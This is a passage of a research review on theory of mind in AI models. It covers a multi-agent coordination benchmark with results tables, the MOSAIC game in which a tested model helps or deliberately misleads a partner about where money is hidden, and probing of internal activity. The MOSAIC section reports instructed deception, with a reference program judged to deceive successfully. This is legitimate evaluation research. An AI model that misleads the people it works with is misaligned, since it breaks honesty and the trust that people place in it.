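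The reference condition reveals all the private facts to every agent. A language model writes the tasks, and the researchers keep only those that agents can complete in this condition. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks were physically impossible even with full information. In the real test, agents get twice as many turns and messages as they needed in the reference condition. After each attempt, the researchers ask agents what the other agents know.

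Juneja and colleagues ran every task three times and emphasise the share of tasks that a model completed all three times. On the harder half of the benchmark, that share was zero for all seven models, though they passed an average of 45 per cent of the belief questions. The researchers conclude that models can often report what a partner knows but can't reliably act on it. They examined 40 failures by hand and classed 37 as failures to coordinate knowledge. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

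The average results over single runs are less one-sided. The table gives them for the four models with no missing runs.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions passed | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
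| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering belief questions. On the hard tasks, every model did much worse at acting but much better at answering belief questions, so those questions were apparently easier. The gap between acting and answering therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. Its designers made the hard tasks by giving the task writer examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed, so the low scores partly reflect how the tasks were made.

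In the reference condition, where everyone knows everything, agents don't have to reason about what others know or decide what to tell whom with a limited number of messages. These are separate skills, since an agent could understand exactly what its partner doesn't know and still use its messages badly.

### MOSAIC: guiding or misleading a partner

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a benchmark in which the tested agent (the subject) tries to influence what another character (the participant) believes. The two stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. Only the subject knows which one, and its job is either to help the participant or to mislead it. Over ten rounds they move, look around and show facial expressions, and in three of those rounds they also talk. The box nearest to the participant then opens.

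The researchers also instruct the subject to reason at one of two levels. At ToM-0, it should act on its own preferences without considering how its behaviour looks, so a competitive subject walks towards the money and reveals where it is. At ToM-1, it should consider what the participant will infer, so a competitive subject should lead the participant to the empty box. The main score is the share of trials that end as predicted. Yan and colleagues put chance at 0.5, but a random walker would score somewhat lower because a participant that ends equally far from both boxes opens neither, which counts as a miss.

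The study tested eleven models that process both images and text, with 50 trials in each of the four conditions. Telling a model to reason at one level or the other produced no reliable change in its behaviour. Most subjects failed to give consistent signals with their movements and gaze. One 14-billion-parameter model gave clear signals in the cooperative conditions, but the participant's choice was almost unrelated to them.

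The reference player, PCM-LLM, is a program by the same researchers with a built-in component for modelling the other character's beliefs. It did well in all four conditions, which shows that the game can be played well. In the competitive ToM-1 condition, its participants tended to go against the subject's movements and gaze, which Yan and colleagues interpret as successful deception. But the subject still mostly moved and looked towards the money, so something else, perhaps what the subject said, must have led the participant away.

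The negative result covers only small models, of at most 15 billion parameters, and nobody has tested people on the game. The result may also be due to the prompt for choosing actions, which told the subject to match its strategy to its "theory of mind order", a phrase that a small model may not be able to act on. Changing what the subject can see, instead of telling it how to reason, would avoid this problem.

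The outcome alone is also not enough to judge the reasoning of models trained on PCM-LLM's recorded games. After this training, one model's score in the competitive ToM-1 condition rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but its signals became no more coherent, so it had evidently not learned the strategy that the score was supposed to detect.

### Looking inside the model

All these interventions change what goes into a model and observe what comes out. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the activity in between. They usually begin with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the activity in one part of the network, the probe estimates the probability that a character believes a given statement as

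$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top x + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied such probes to *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. Many heads revealed whether a statement was true given the whole story. A smaller group in the middle layers also revealed, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether it was true from the main character's point of view. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found both points of view in a model that processes video.

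Decoding a belief this way doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a network playing the box game registers the barrier and the swap but chooses its box only by the size of the treats. A probe could combine the two facts to predict the opponent's false belief accurately, even though that belief plays no part in the network's choice. The probe was trained to predict the belief, and that training gives no information about how the rest of the network uses the same activity.

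To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to alter the network's activity and see what happens to its answer. In the box game, they would shift the activity so that the probe reads "the opponent missed the swap" instead of "the opponent saw it". The network's choice should switch from the small treat to the large one, and its information about where both treats are should stay intact. The choice should stay the same on trials where the opponent's belief makes no difference. If it changes on those trials too, the shift may have just made the network choose large treats more often. If the shift doesn't change the network's choices at all, the network may not use the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere.

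*Video-Only ToM* (2026) uses probes to find the attention heads that best distinguish right from wrong answers on theory-of-mind tasks, then alters the activity of the most sensitive ones. The heads it found were concentrated in the middle layers, and the signal weakened in later layers, nearer the model's output. This is another reason not to assume that information a probe can detect will affect the answer.

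An intervention that raises a model's accuracy may not do so by improving its reasoning about beliefs. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) altered the activity of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, while it answered questions about 1,000 BigToM stories. Its accuracy rose from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. If the questions had two possible answers, as BigToM's usually do, the improved model still scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and the intervention may mainly have weakened a preference for the wrong answer.

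Chulo and Joshi then used probes for 45 kinds of mental activity and found that the model also showed more activity associated with perceiving and valuing emotions and less associated with analytical thinking. They conclude that emotional understanding, not analysis, produced the improvement, but the probes show only that these changes accompanied the higher score. Testing whether they caused it would require repeating the intervention while holding the emotion-related activity at its original level, and seeing whether the improvement disappears.
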